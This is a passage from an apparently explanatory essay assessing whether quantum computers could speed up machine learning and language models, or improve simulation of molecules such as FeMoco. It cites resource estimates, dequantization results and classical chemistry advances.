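The algorithm relies on the matrix's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the matrix multiplies by a single number, called the eigenvalue. This matrix doubles (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 1.

1. Prepare a state whose amplitudes are the entries of b, here 1 and 0.
2. Split the state into eigenvectors and record each one's eigenvalue in extra qubits. Here b is ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1).
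3. Divide each part by its eigenvalue, which gives ¼(1, 1) + ½(1, −1) = (0.75, −0.25). This step sometimes fails, and then the algorithm starts again.
4. Erase the record of the eigenvalues.

The answer is correct, but it is a quantum state whose amplitudes are in the ratio 3 to −1. Measuring it gives "first entry" with 90% probability and "second entry" with 10%, and reveals neither the number 0.75 nor the minus sign.

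In a 2015 commentary, *Read the Fine Print*, Aaronson listed what has to hold for the exponential speedup to survive:

- The computer has to load b into amplitudes quickly. Reading in N numbers one at a time already takes N steps.
- The matrix has to be easy for a quantum computer to apply, for example because each row has only a few non-zero entries.
- The matrix has to be well-conditioned, meaning that its largest stretching factor is not too many times its smallest. The running time of the original algorithm grows with the square of this ratio.
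- The user has to be content with a summary of x, such as an average. Recovering all N entries takes at least N runs.

The usual proposal for meeting the first condition is quantum random access memory (QRAM), which a quantum computer can consult at many addresses in superposition. Nobody has built a large QRAM. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) point out that keeping one running would take so many classical processors that those processors could often solve the problem without a quantum computer.

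### Tang's classical algorithm

In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that seemed to meet all of these conditions. Its input is a huge table of customers and products, and it assumes that most people's tastes are mixtures of a few basic types. It outputs a single product that a given customer will probably like, so nobody needs to read out the whole quantum state. Its running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the table's size.

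Kerenidis and Prakash also described how to store the data. Each row of the table becomes a tree. The bottom level holds the squares of the row's entries, and each branching point holds the sum of the squares beneath it. A quantum computer with QRAM can quickly turn such a tree into amplitudes.

Ewin Tang, then an 18-year-old undergraduate working with Aaronson, set out in 2018 to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum one's speed, but found one that nearly did. The same tree lets a classical computer pick an entry at random with probability proportional to its square, by starting at the top and going left or right at each branching point with odds given by the two sums. Measuring the quantum state would give the same distribution. Tang's algorithm samples a modest number of rows and columns this way, builds a small table that approximates the large one, and uses it to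 make the recommendation. Its running time also grows only with a power of the logarithm of the table's size.

Researchers call this dequantization, and they soon dequantized quantum algorithms for several other data-analysis tasks. The exponential speedup had come from comparing a quantum computer that had well-organised data with a classical computer that did not. HHL itself keeps its speedup for matrices that have few nonzero entries per row but no small set of underlying patterns, because equations with such matrices can encode any quantum computation.

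Dequantized algorithms are still slower than the quantum originals. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) reports a quartic (fourth-power) gap that no classical algorithm can close. That could matter in practice, since Babbush and colleagues found that quartic speedups can outweigh the overhead of error correction. But the quantum algorithms would still need a large, fast QRAM.

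### The cost of a full training run

Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed a way to train a neural network with an algorithm like HHL. Training is nonlinear because each adjustment depends on products of weights. Their method treats each product as a separate unknown, which makes the equations linear but far more numerous. It then combines many training steps into one system of equations, which a quantum computer would solve in a time that grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of weights. The method requires errors to shrink from step to step and the network to have few non-zero weights.

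*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates when quantum-enhanced training would become faster than classical training for an image-recognition network, over 100 training steps. It assumes the user needs to read out only 100 weights.

| What the estimate includes | Network size at break-even | Running time at break-even |
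|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | about 1,000 weights | about 30 years |
| Loading and readout as well | about a million weights | about 300 billion years |
| The whole method, against ordinary training | about 10²¹ weights | over 3 trillion years |

The first two rows compare the quantum computer with a classical computer solving the same inflated equations, which is a poor way to train a network. Only the last row compares it with the training methods developers use. A network of 10²¹ weights would be a billion times the size of one with a trillion weights.

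Even beyond that size, the gain would be small. A classical computer has to calculate the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) before the quantum computer can start. Ordinary training does this at every step and the quantum method does it once every 100 steps, so the quantum method could save at most a factor of about 100. If a tenth of the weights must be read out, it has no advantage at any size.

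Most of the hardware assumptions favour the quantum computer. Wolf and colleagues assume that its slowest logic gate takes 10 nanoseconds and that the classical computer performs only a billion operations a second, about half a million times fewer than the chip that Hoefler and colleagues imagined. But Wolf and colleagues had to use an older and slower quantum solver, because nobody has published a detailed estimate of the computing resources that the newer ones need. A better solver would bring the break-even point closer but would not raise the limit of 100.

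### Quantum neural networks

Another approach uses the quantum computer itself as the model. A quantum neural network is a quantum circuit with adjustable gates. The input data determine the settings of some gates, and measuring the circuit gives the prediction. A classical computer then adjusts the remaining gates to reduce the error. These circuits can be short enough to run on today's quantum computers, which explains much of their popularity.

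In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues found that large circuits of this kind are usually impossible to train. A circuit with no special design spreads the state of its n qubits almost evenly over all 2ⁿ amplitudes. Almost any setting of the gates then gives nearly the same average measurement, so a small adjustment to one gate changes the result by an amount that shrinks exponentially with n. Researchers call this a barren plateau because the landscape of possible settings is flat nearly everywhere.

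If the variance of the gradient halves with every added qubit, a typical gradient at 50 qubits is about 2⁻²⁵, or 3 in 100 million. Measurement results are random, so detecting a gradient that small takes about 2⁵⁰ runs of the circuit. At a million runs a second, it would take about 36 years to find out which way to adjust a single gate.

Some circuits provably avoid barren plateaus, and Marco Cerezo and colleagues examined why in *Does Provable Absence of Barren Plateaus Imply Classical Simulability?* (2023). Barren plateaus arise because the circuit explores an exponentially large space, and the known ways to avoid them keep the computation inside a much smaller part of it. A classical computer can usually simulate that smaller part, sometimes after a quantum computer has made an initial set of measurements. When it can, the circuit doesn't need to be trained on quantum hardware.

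*The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) gives the example of quantum convolutional networks, which shrink their input layer by layer. Their gradients fade only polynomially, but classical computers can simulate these networks efficiently given suitable measurements of the data.

Cerezo and colleagues did not prove that this always happens. A circuit might start from a well-chosen setting in a region that isn't flat, or have structure that nobody has yet learned to simulate. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues found an exception in 2025. They proved that a family of quantum models for generating data is easy to train but, under standard assumptions, hard for a classical computer to imitate. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, call this an existence proof and say that practical uses are a long way off.

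### What the benchmarks show

Papers on quantum machine learning often report that a quantum model beat a classical one. Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld of the quantum computing company Xanadu checked such claims in *Better than Classical?* (2024). They trained twelve popular quantum models on 160 datasets covering six kinds of yes-or-no classification task, including telling handwritten digits apart and recognising simple patterns of stripes. They systematically tuned the settings of every model and compared the quantum models with standard classical ones, such as small neural networks.

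The classical models did better overall. Bowles and colleagues also removed the entangling gates, which link qubits in ways that separate qubits cannot reproduce, from some of the quantum models. The altered models often did as well as the originals or better, so in those cases the originals' performance had not depended on entanglement.

The study simulated at most 18 qubits on classical computers, so it could not have detected an advantage that appears only in large circuits. But it casts doubt on the many favourable results from circuits of that size. *Quantum Artificial Intelligence for Mission-Critical Systems* (Sai and Buyya, 2025) likewise finds that quantum machine learning has not consistently outperformed classical methods.

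In *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the company Multiverse Computing, put quantum circuits inside a large language model. They took an open model with 30 billion parameters and replaced eight of its 48 layers with 32 small circuits of eight qubits each, joined by simple classical layers. The new part had 145,281 parameters, compared with about 5 billion in the layers it replaced, yet the model predicted unseen text only about 1% worse than before. They trained the circuits in simulation and then ran them on a 156-qubit IBM processor.

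A small classical network with the same number of parameters did slightly better than the quantum version in all but one comparison. The quantum version also improved when Amoussou and colleagues switched off the entangling gates or froze the circuits at random settings, although they ran each of those tests only once or twice. The most likely explanation is that the model hardly needed those eight layers. Amoussou and colleagues claim no quantum advantage and say they wanted to find out whether such a hybrid could be built and run.

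### Learning from quantum data

The strongest case for quantum machine learning involves data that are themselves quantum, such as the state of a material before anyone has measured it. Suppose an experiment produces many copies of an unknown state of n qubits. A conventional laboratory measures each copy separately and analyses the results on a classical computer. A quantum computer can store two copies and measure them together. Huang and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some questions about the state, measuring copies separately requires a number of copies that grows exponentially with n, while measuring them in pairs requires a number that grows only in proportion to n.

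This advantage doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard. The separate measurements destroy information that no later calculation can recover, so even a superintelligence couldn't match the advantage using only classical computers. This is true of very few quantum advantages.

But the quantum states have to reach the quantum computer intact, and Tomašev and colleagues note that transferring them from other devices is still difficult. They add that it is unclear which practical problems would benefit. Quantum sensors could supply such data, but text, computer code and video don't consist of quantum states, so the result does not extend to training a language model. A quantum computer could, however, produce training data for a classical AI that models chemistry, and Tomašev and colleagues suspect this will be its first useful contribution to AI.

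### An exponential advantage on ordinary data?

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues, several of them at Google Quantum AI, announced an exponential quantum advantage on ordinary classical data without QRAM. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, reads data one item at a time without storing it.

Many quantum algorithms, including Grover's, need an operation that takes a table of N entries, each marked 0 or 1, and flips the sign of the amplitude of every entry marked 1. Zhao and colleagues build this operation gradually. As each random item from the table arrives, the quantum computer rotates that entry's amplitude by a tiny angle if its value is 1, then discards the item. Each entry turns up about equally often, so after enough items the small rotations add up to a half turn, which flips the sign. The error is about N divided by the number of items read.

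With this method, a small quantum computer can sort items into two classes or find the main pattern in a dataset. Its memory needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features (the measured properties of each item). Zhao and colleagues prove that, to match it on every such dataset with the same amount of data, a classical computer needs memory that grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of features. If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays fixed, a classical computer with less memory than that needs more than polynomially many extra items. As with quantum data, the proof relies only on quantum mechanics, so no cleverer classical algorithm could overturn it.

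Researchers estimate that a quantum method using fewer than 60 logical qubits could match classical methods that use ten thousand to a million times as much memory, on film reviews and single-cell measurements of gene activity. They calculated these figures on classical computers, partly from the method's mathematical guarantees, and have not run it on quantum hardware.

The theorem holds only if each item has just a few non-zero features, the equations are well-conditioned, and the item to be classified is not too close to the boundary between the classes. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) notes that the method assumes independent samples and needs more of them when they are correlated. Zhao and colleagues proved the classical limit using specially constructed datasets, so a classical shortcut might exist for film reviews, even though their quantum algorithm works on any dataset that meets the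 conditions.

The quantum computer saves memory. It still has to read all the data, and Zhao and colleagues concede that a classical computer with enough memory would take a comparable time and might well be faster. A million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, which would easily fit on a phone. In *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, the Substack writer amithagar therefore calls the result a compression, not a speedup, and adds that 60 logical qubits would take hundreds of thousands of physical ones on current designs.

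Later work confirms the advantage but shows that it can require a lot of data. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026) extends it to data about networks. *The Quartic Gap* proves a version for systems of linear equations with N unknowns, in which the quantum computer reads about N³log²N items and a classical computer needs at least about N/log²N bits of memory. For a million unknowns, ignoring constants, the quantum computer would read about 4 × 10²⁰ items, and the theorem would guarantee only that a classical computer needs at least about 2,500 bits of memory.

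According to *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026), the quantum state has to survive while the whole stream of data arrives. The data also have to control a computation that is already running, which current quantum computers generally do not allow. Markidis therefore used DNA sequences to test a version that prepares the circuits in advance. In simulation, it matched related sequences with 99% accuracy after reading about half as many samples as the data contained. But even a nine-qubit circuit built from 1,024 samples needed more than 400,000 successive layers of gates, far too many for today's machines. Preparing circuits in advance also gives up the method's proven memory advantage.

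Tomašev and colleagues imagine a language model with an attached quantum memory that would take in everything the model ever reads, using fewer than 300 logical qubits. The model could query that memory only in certain ways and only a limited number of times. Such a memory might be useful to an AI on a spacecraft, where memory is scarce, but an AI in a data centre could use more disks instead.

### What it would take to speed up language models

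Running an existing language model on a quantum computer would be extremely slow. The model that Amoussou and colleagues used multiplies by about 3 billion weights to produce each word fragment. Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical quantum computer could do about 10,500 multiplications a second, so it would need more than three days per fragment. Their classical chip could do the same arithmetic in about six microseconds.

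Tomašev and colleagues argue that because a quantum computer can run any classical network, developers could add quantum operations to one and train the result, which could be no worse than the original and might be much better. This is true of what the network could represent, but every ordinary multiplication in it would still run at the speed of error-corrected quantum hardware, so the quantum operations would have to make up for a slowdown of about ten orders of magnitude.

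Training is another obstacle. A classical network gets the gradients for all its weights from one backward pass, which takes about twice as long as making a prediction. A quantum circuit generally has to run at least twice for each adjustable gate, because measuring it destroys the intermediate results. With a trillion adjustable gates and a million runs a second, a single training step would take more than three weeks, even without the repetitions needed to average out randomness. To be practical to train, a quantum model would have to work with far fewer adjustable numbers than a classical one, and there is no sign of that in benchmarks so far.

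Loading ten trillion word fragments of text once, at 17 bits each, would take about two days at the gigabit per second that Hoefler and colleagues allow. But quantum algorithms usually query their data many times. With quantum oracle sketching, the amount of data needed grows with the square of the number of queries, so loading enough data for a thousand queries would take more than 5,000 years.

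*Quantum Attention by Overlap Interference* (2026) proposes a quantum version of self-attention, the core operation language models use to weigh earlier words when predicting the next one. It proves that training this version scales better than training the classical one, provided the training signal does not fade too fast as the lists of numbers representing words get longer. Simulations suggest that long sequences can meet this condition. But better scaling for one operation is far from enough to speed up a whole training run, as Wolf and colleagues' estimates show.

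Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, might suit quantum computers better. The rules of a game are short, so there is hardly any data to load, yet playing it well can take enormous calculation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a way around the loading problem. However, its known general-purpose speedups are mostly quadratic, and the quantum neural networks tried in it run into barren plateaus and handle only toy problems.

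To speed up the training of large language models, quantum hardware would need a method that learns ordinary text with a far larger than quadratic speedup, avoids barren plateaus without becoming easy to simulate, and requires few readings of the data and only a short output. No known method comes close to this. In Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao writes that the April result does not yet imply any immediate use for language models. The post compares quantum AI today with machine learning before deep learning, when researchers relied on theory because they could not yet experiment at scale. Researchers may well use large quantum computers to find methods that nobody can justify theoretically, as they did with large classical computers, but so far this is a hope without evidence behind it.

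Sevilla and Moreno left open whether quantum machine learning would make AI much more capable. On present evidence it would not, so forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can leave out quantum computers. So can forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each advance speeds up the next. That process would run on classical chips, and a company or government that also had a quantum computer would gain no clear lead in training. A superintelligence might discover a quantum learning method that people have missed, but it could also look for better classical methods, which it could use immediately on its existing hardware.

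## Simulating molecules and materials

Molecules are quantum systems, so a quantum computer can represent one directly, without the difficulty of loading data that text and images pose. Chemistry is the field where a quantum computer is most likely to give a superintelligence something it could not get from classical chips. Researchers disagree about how much it would gain, partly because chemists using classical computers keep solving the problems that quantum researchers choose as targets.

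### Why electrons are hard to simulate

The basic task in calculating electronic structure is to find the ground state, the lowest-energy state of the electrons for given positions of the atomic nuclei.

An orbital is a place in a molecule for up to two electrons, one of each spin (a quantum property with two values, up and down). With 54 orbitals and 27 electrons of each spin, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ ways to arrange the electrons of one spin, and so about 4 × 10³⁰ ways to arrange all 54 electrons. The ground state can have an amplitude for every one of these configurations, which is more than any classical computer could store. A quantum computer needs only 108 qubits to represent the state, one for each spin in each orbital. A value of 1 means that an electron of that spin is in the orbital, and 0 means that none is.

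Electrons repel each other, so where one is likely to be depends on where the others are, and a classical computer can't treat them one at a time without approximating. The simplest approximation, Hartree–Fock, counts only the average repulsion on each electron from the rest, and it yields a single configuration (one assignment of electrons to orbitals). In most organic molecules that configuration dominates, and classical methods can add the small corrections. In strongly correlated molecules, which often contain several metal atoms, many configurations matter. *Elucidating Reaction Mechanisms on Quantum Computers* (Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues, 2016) puts the limit of the traditional exact method at 18 electrons in 18 orbitals, or about 2.4 billion configurations.

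The answer also has to be very accurate, because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy differences. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 5 kcal/mol changes it several thousandfold. Chemists call accuracy to within 1 kcal/mol "chemical accuracy."

### From trial state to energy

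A quantum computer finds the energy in three steps:

1. **Prepare a trial state.** This is a guess at the ground state. The simplest guess is the Hartree–Fock configuration, which requires only setting the right qubits to 1. Better guesses combine many configurations and come from an approximate classical calculation.
2. **Simulate the evolution in time.** A state with a definite energy E changes in only one way as time passes: all its amplitudes rotate together in the complex plane, at a rate proportional to E. To reproduce this, the computer splits the molecule's energy into many simple terms, such as the repulsion between two electrons, and applies each term in turn for a very short time. The shorter the slices, the smaller the error. Newer algorithms replace this step with a cheaper operation whose rotation also reveals the energy.
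3. **Read the energy by phase estimation.** The computer adds a qubit with equal amplitudes for 0 and 1, and lets the molecule evolve only in the part of the superposition where that qubit is 1. The two parts then differ by the rotation, and interference between them turns the angle into a measurable bit.

Suppose that one unit of time rotates the amplitudes by 5/8 of a turn, which is 0.101 in binary. Four units give 2½ turns, which has the same effect as half a turn. Half a turn flips the sign of the amplitude, so the measurement gives 1, the last binary digit, with certainty. Two units give 1¼ turns. The computer subtracts the quarter turn contributed by the last digit, which leaves one full turn. A full turn has no effect, so the middle digit is 0. One unit gives 5/8 of a turn, and subtracting the 1/8 contributed by the digits already measured leaves half a turn, so the first digit is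 1. Each extra digit doubles the longest evolution time, so ten times the accuracy takes about ten times as long.

A trial state usually combines the ground state with states of higher energy. Phase estimation picks one of these states at random, with a probability equal to its weight (its squared amplitude) in the trial state. The computer needs about five runs on average to find the ground state if its weight is one fifth, and about a million if its weight is one in a million.

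### Ten years of estimates for FeMoco

The standard test case is FeMoco, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulphur atoms and one carbon atom at the active site of the enzyme nitrogenase. Bacteria use nitrogenase to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at room temperature and normal pressure, whereas fertiliser factories use the Haber–Bosch process, which needs high temperatures and pressures. Nobody knows exactly how FeMoco catalyses the reaction.

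Reiher and colleagues made the first detailed estimate of what a quantum computer would need to calculate FeMoco's energy. Their model, now called FeMoco-54, has the 54 electrons and 54 orbitals of the example above. The calculation would need only 111 logical qubits, but error correction would raise this to about 180 million physical qubits, and it would take 130 days. Even this was optimistic, because they assumed the computer could perform an error-corrected gate every 10 nanoseconds. *Qubitization of Arbitrary Basis Quantum Chemistry Leveraging Sparsity and Low Rank Factorization* (2019) calculated that just preparing the special states those gates use would occupy four million qubits for more than a decade.

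Better algorithms then reduced the computation needed, mainly by describing the repulsion between electrons more compactly. *Even more efficient quantum computations of chemistry through tensor hypercontraction* (2020) estimated that the calculation would need about four million physical qubits and under four days. *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (Low, King and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of Toffoli gates for FeMoco-54 fell from 50 trillion in the first estimate to 341 million in its own, although the number of logical qubits rose from 111 to 1,137. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) recalculated that paper's estimates of machine size and running time and agreed to within 3%.

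The latest savings come from error correction. Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026), in *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, packed logical qubits more tightly. Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, used a kind of superconducting qubit that the company Alice & Bob is developing. Cat qubits strongly suppress one of the two basic types of error, so the computer needs to correct only the other. These are the estimates for FeMoco-54:

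| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Reiher and colleagues, 2016 | 180 million | 130 days |
| Low and colleagues, 2025 | 3.2 million | 2.7 hours |
| Low and colleagues, 2026, smallest machine | 89,000 | under a month |
| Low and colleagues, 2026, least qubit-time | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues, 2026 | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |

The first row is for a calculation ten times as precise as the others, so the table somewhat exaggerates the progress. The last row depends on hardware that nobody has built at scale, in which the suppressed type of error would have to occur only about once in 10¹⁶ operations. With an extra layer of protection, once in 10¹¹ would be enough, but the machine would then need about 12,000 qubits.

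Calculating one energy is also only a small part of the work. To explain how FeMoco makes ammonia, chemists would have to compare the energies of many intermediate structures, and Reiher and colleagues note that a reaction network can have thousands of steps. At 1.1 hours each, a thousand energies would take about six weeks. That is practical, but all these running times depend on having a good trial state.

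### The trouble with the trial state

*Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examined that assumption. The team calculated how much weight the best single configuration has in the ground state of iron–sulphur clusters of increasing size. The weight fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms, to about one in ten million for FeMoco. With that configuration as the trial state, a calculation of 8.6 hours (the 2025 estimate for a larger model of FeMoco) would need about ten million repetitions, or nearly 10,000 years.

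The same thing happens in any system made of many similar parts. If a guess has a weight of 90% for each of a hundred independent parts, its weight for the whole system is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

Finding a better trial state takes a better classical calculation. For a quantum computer to have an exponential advantage, it needs a molecule for which classical computers can find a good trial state but not an accurate energy estimate. Lee and colleagues found no convincing example. In their tests on a cluster with two iron atoms, improving the trial state also improved the classical energy estimate, and both improvements took a manageable amount of computation.

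A quantum computer could instead prepare the ground state of an easier problem and slowly change that problem into the real one. This works if the energy gap between the ground state and the next state stays large throughout the change. Lee and colleagues tried many starting points for a simplified two-iron cluster, and the time required varied by eight orders of magnitude. Choosing a good starting point again required knowledge of the answer.

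They also found that, for chains of up to 120 carbon atoms, the computation needed for an accurate classical method rose almost in proportion to the chain's length. For a standard model of a magnet, it rose almost in proportion to the number of sites, up to a thousand. They conclude that evidence for an exponential quantum advantage "across chemical space has yet to be found", though some particular molecules might still offer one.

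This conclusion applies only to ground states, and it leaves room for polynomial speedups, which could still be valuable. As *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (2024) points out, chemists want answers for molecules of limited size and with limited accuracy, so how the required computing resources grow for ever larger molecules doesn't settle whether a quantum or classical computer is more useful.

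### A classical answer for FeMoco

In January 2026 Chan's group calculated the ground-state energy of FeMoco on classical computers (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*). They used FeMoco-76, the larger of the two standard models, which has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. Earlier calculations of this kind had errors of around 63 kcal/mol.

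The metal atoms in FeMoco behave like small magnets that point up or down. There are 35 plausible arrangements, and the possible positions of a few extra electrons bring the number of candidates to 78,750. Zhai and colleagues evaluated all of them with a crude method, kept 840, and applied increasingly accurate methods to those. The low-energy candidates were fairly simple, in that a single configuration described each of them well, provided that spin-up and spin-down electrons could have differently shaped orbitals. The hard part was ranking the candidates by energy.

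Two methods gave energies within about 0.6 kcal/mol of each other. Zhai and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 1.25 kcal/mol, which is close to chemical accuracy. The more computationally intensive method took about 2.8 million processor-core hours. It would take 46 seconds on the supercomputer Frontier if it could use the machine with perfect efficiency, compared with the 8.6 hours that Low and colleagues estimated in 2025 for a quantum computer.

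To reach chemical accuracy, both methods extrapolated from a series of less accurate calculations, and no theorem limits the extrapolation error. Without extrapolation, the classical calculation would take about 23 hours on an ideal Frontier, somewhat longer than the quantum estimate. Kroell and colleagues, who are developing quantum hardware, no longer treat FeMoco as a demonstration of quantum advantage and use it only to compare quantum methods.

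The classical result also helps quantum computers. With the new orbitals, a single configuration has an overlap of about 0.45 with the states near the bottom of the energy range, so a quantum computer would need only a few runs instead of ten million. This fits Lee and colleagues' argument, because the insight that made the quantum method workable also made it less necessary.

Chan's group succeeded without a faster computer because they understood what kind of state they were looking for. A superintelligence would presumably find many more shortcuts like this.

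### Cost and silent errors

Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, compared the costs of quantum and classical calculation for seven difficult problems: FeMoco, two smaller iron–sulphur clusters, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, and three models of a ruthenium catalyst. They assumed that a full-size quantum computer would cost $7,000 an hour, today's price for a machine with just 36 qubits. Even at that generous price, classical calculation was cheaper for every problem except FeMoco. To compete on the other six, the quantum computer would have to cost less than about $1,400 an hour. For FeMoco, the break-even price was between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how they extrapolated the classical cost.

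A molecule's size was a poor guide to how hard it was to simulate. The break-even price was about $170 an hour for an iron–sulphur cluster with 36 orbitals, but about 11 cents an hour for a ruthenium model with 100 orbitals. A superintelligence with a quantum computer would therefore have good reason to use it selectively.

Koh and colleagues also found a serious weakness in classical methods. A published classical energy for the drug-metabolising enzyme was too high by 31.8 thousandths of a hartree, or about 20 kcal/mol. When they repeated the calculation, it passed the usual test of convergence even though its answer was wrong. They found the better answer only by starting the calculation from a different point.

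A quantum computer would not automatically have caught this mistake. A trial state taken from the wrong classical solution had a weight of less than one in ten billion in the right one, so phase estimation would almost never have reached the ground state. But a quantum computer could still check independently whether a proposed state has the energy calculated by the classical method, and starting from several different guesses might reveal a lower energy. For a superintelligence that had to rely on a long chain of simulations, such a check might be more useful than the time saved.

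### Dynamics and strongly correlated materials

The case for quantum computers is strongest for simulating dynamics, meaning how a quantum system changes over time, such as what electrons do after a molecule absorbs light or how a material responds to a sudden pulse. These simulations often avoid the main obstacle to finding ground states, which is preparing a suitable starting state.

Quantum dynamics is hard to simulate on classical computers. The best general classical methods compress a quantum state by keeping only a limited amount of entanglement between its parts. Ground states often have little entanglement, but in many systems entanglement grows steadily with time, and the size of the compressed description then grows exponentially. Simulating quantum dynamics in general is also as hard as anything a quantum computer can do efficiently, so a fast classical method for every such simulation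 could also be used to factor large numbers. A fast classical factoring method would not necessarily make these simulations fast, so even a superintelligence that discovered one might still need a quantum computer for dynamics.

That argument covers quantum dynamics in general, and the cases chemists care about may be easier. Lee and colleagues note that heavy atoms often move almost classically, and that contact with the surroundings can suppress quantum effects. Koh and colleagues still suggest electron dynamics as a better target than further ground-state energies.

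Strongly correlated materials are the other main candidate. They include high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at much higher temperatures than ordinary superconductors do. Physicists still debate how they work. Several kinds of order compete in strongly correlated materials and differ only slightly in energy, so an approximation can easily give the wrong one. Classical methods have made progress on simplified models, and Lee and colleagues think the computation these methods need may grow only polynomially, but they could not yet test how fast the errors shrink in three dimensions because the calculations took too much computing power.

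A superintelligence with a laboratory could make a sample of a material and measure it instead of simulating it. Simulation would help most with materials that nobody has made yet and with properties that instruments cannot measure. For example, a quantum computer might let a superintelligence screen thousands of possible superconductors and make only the most promising few.

### Has AlphaFold made quantum simulation pointless?

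Mazeika's question about AlphaFold is fairly easy to answer, because AlphaFold solves a different problem. It predicts the shape that a protein, a chain of amino acids, folds into. Classical physics approximates the forces between a protein's atoms quite well, and AlphaFold had plenty of examples to learn from. *QFold* (Casares, Campos and Martin-Delgado, 2021) reports about 172,000 proteins with known structures and more than 200 million known sequences. Comparing the sequences of related proteins also gives clues about which parts of the chain touch.

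Electronic structure has neither advantage. Electrons behave in a thoroughly quantum way, and accurate data are scarce because experiments don't measure a molecule's total electronic energy and the most accurate calculations take a lot of computing time. Chemists have known for years where the atoms are in FeMoco, the cluster at nitrogenase's active site, but they still disagree about its electronic structure. An AI could therefore predict nitrogenase's shape perfectly without knowing how the enzyme makes ammonia.

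Moreno, who publishes as Casares, doubted that a quantum AlphaFold would beat the original, and had studied one approach in *QFold*. *QFold* starts from an AlphaFold-like guess at the angles between neighbouring parts of the protein chain, then improves it with a quantum version of the Metropolis algorithm. The Metropolis algorithm makes random changes, always accepting those that lower the energy and sometimes accepting those that raise it. In theory, the quantum version gives a roughly quadratic speedup.

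Casares and colleagues simulated the method on very small protein fragments, with 64 to 4,096 possible configurations, and found a polynomial speedup. They also ran a minimal version on an IBM quantum computer. They hoped the method could become competitive on a large fault-tolerant machine, but its speedup would be at most about quadratic, so it would face the same overheads as Grover's algorithm. Quantum computers are more likely to help with the small part of a protein where a reaction takes place, especially if that part contains metal atoms.

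### Learned models and quantum training data

Machine learning is also improving classical simulation of electrons. A neural-network wavefunction takes a configuration of the electrons as input and returns its amplitude. Training adjusts the network to lower the energy of the resulting state. This requires no example solutions, because no state can have less energy than the ground state, so a lower energy is always closer to the true ground-state value. The network replaces an impossibly long list of 4 × 10³⁰ amplitudes with a much smaller set of weights, but nobody can guarantee that it will be accurate. Koh and colleagues cite a 2026 calculation on FeMoco that combined such a network, QiankunNet, with a random-sampling method and took 1.75 hours on 1,280 nodes of a supercomputer.

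Density functional theory, the most widely used method in computational chemistry, calculates the energy from the density of electrons at each point in space, without using amplitudes. An exact formula for this exists, but nobody knows it, so chemists use approximations. Luise, Huang and Vogels (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained a neural network called Skala to approximate the unknown part. Its error on a standard collection of tests was 2.8 kcal/mol, lower than that of the best conventional formulas of a type that needs more computation. Skala became more accurate as the training data grew.

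Those tests cover main-group chemistry, which leaves out transition metals such as iron and molybdenum. Skala could learn main-group chemistry because classical methods can produce large amounts of accurate data about it. Very little such data exists for strongly correlated metal compounds, and a quantum computer could help supply it. By Low and colleagues' 2026 estimate, a machine with two million qubits would need 48 minutes to calculate each energy of a molecule like FeMoco-54, so it could produce about 11,000 a year.

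A quantum computer would still need a surrogate model to simulate how molecules move. Such a simulation can require millions or billions of energies, and calculating a million at 48 minutes each would take about 90 years. In *From sparse quantum-computing data to atomistic simulation with universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Do, Yoshida and colleagues (2026) made such a surrogate by refining a model that already predicted the energies and forces of many kinds of atoms. They refined it with 26 energies from calculations that used a quantum computer.

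The results were mixed. For a reaction inside a carbon nanotube, training on examples of the same reaction outside the tube cut the error in the energy barrier from 15.4 to 4.8 kcal/mol but raised the error in the product's energy from 7.3 to 12.2 kcal/mol. Training on fourteen examples of water entering a porous material brought predictions for millions of other positions closer to the reference values, and training on nine examples of carbon monoxide on a metal particle corrected the model's prediction of where the molecule binds most strongly.

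These experiments show that a few accurate energies can improve a surrogate model, but they don't yet show a need for quantum hardware. The quantum part of each calculation covered at most four electrons in four orbitals, which have only 36 configurations, few enough for any laptop to handle. Training data from quantum computers would help a superintelligence only with molecules that its own classical methods could not treat accurately. Zhai and colleagues think that classical calculations could supply training data even for nitrogenase.

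### Simulation in place of experiments

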